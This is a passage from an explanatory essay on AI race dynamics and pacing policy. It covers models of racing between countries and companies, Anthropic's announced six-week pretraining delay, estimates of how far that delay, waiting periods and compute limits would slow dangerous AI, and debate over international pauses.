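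Much of the disagreement is about how far one side's restraint influences the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens, which is roughly what Tan's model assumes. They consider such certainty unrealistic. In 2025 they argued that no real race to AGI was under way, partly because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved freely between countries. They mainly recommend international agreements with inspections and penalties. They are less sure about threatening to sabotage a rival's project, because this could escalate into military strikes.

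Companies also compete within countries. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts spending towards speed and raises the chance of doom if AGI arrives. Above a critical market size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, much as Tan's rivals do. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make doom more or less likely, depending on whether the market is above or below that critical size.

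Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think policies such as consolidation, limits on resources and a cautious public project could help in some circumstances. But consolidation would leave AI in fewer hands, which might reduce the chance of doom but also make a good future less likely.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI company, chose to delay pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from that month to January. It wanted at least six more weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. Amodei (2026), who announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk of disaster depends heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, and rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with fixed odds.

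A passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) says that no safety incident prompted the pause. It calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and are seldom more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers.

The AI Futures Project was less impressed. In Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), it estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This implies that about 94% of the progress expected in those six weeks would still happen.

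The gap probably has several causes. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, so the model it starts training in January can use better methods than one it started in November. Its researchers can keep using existing models to speed up their work. Other companies haven't stopped, and if one of them is going to develop the dangerous capabilities first, a delay at Anthropic will hardly change when that happens.

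Other measures would have larger effects, according to estimates that aren't strictly comparable because they use different endpoints. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training each new frontier model before using it for AI research, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested both lengths in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimated the effect of limiting research on new capabilities to 15% of computing power from January 2027.

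| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% limit on computing power | Rapid self-improvement by AI | about 1 year |

The waiting rules cause delays more than twice as long as a single wait, presumably because they apply to every new model. The delays still last only a few months, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. A limit on computing power is harder to get around because it slows the research itself.

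Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait amounts to slowing down to 85. That may be fair as a judgement about the date, since governments and everyone else are estimated to get only two or three more days to prepare for dangerous AI. But that estimate doesn't measure how much safer the next model will be, and Anthropic gets six extra weeks to prepare for that model. Better security could also preserve the lead that makes a later pause possible. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post adds that the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which may matter more than the delay.

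The larger disagreement is about how much time humanity needs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate one. He thinks it should resume only if China seems determined to race, and then go as slowly as it can without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and says authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first.

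Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead to work on safety. This needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. He is more worried about government-imposed pauses, which could drive research into military or secret projects, or become permanent. They could also let better chips and algorithms accumulate, making progress explosive once it resumes. But a company acting alone can't wait long. If its closest rival is two months behind, it can wait at most two months before losing its lead.
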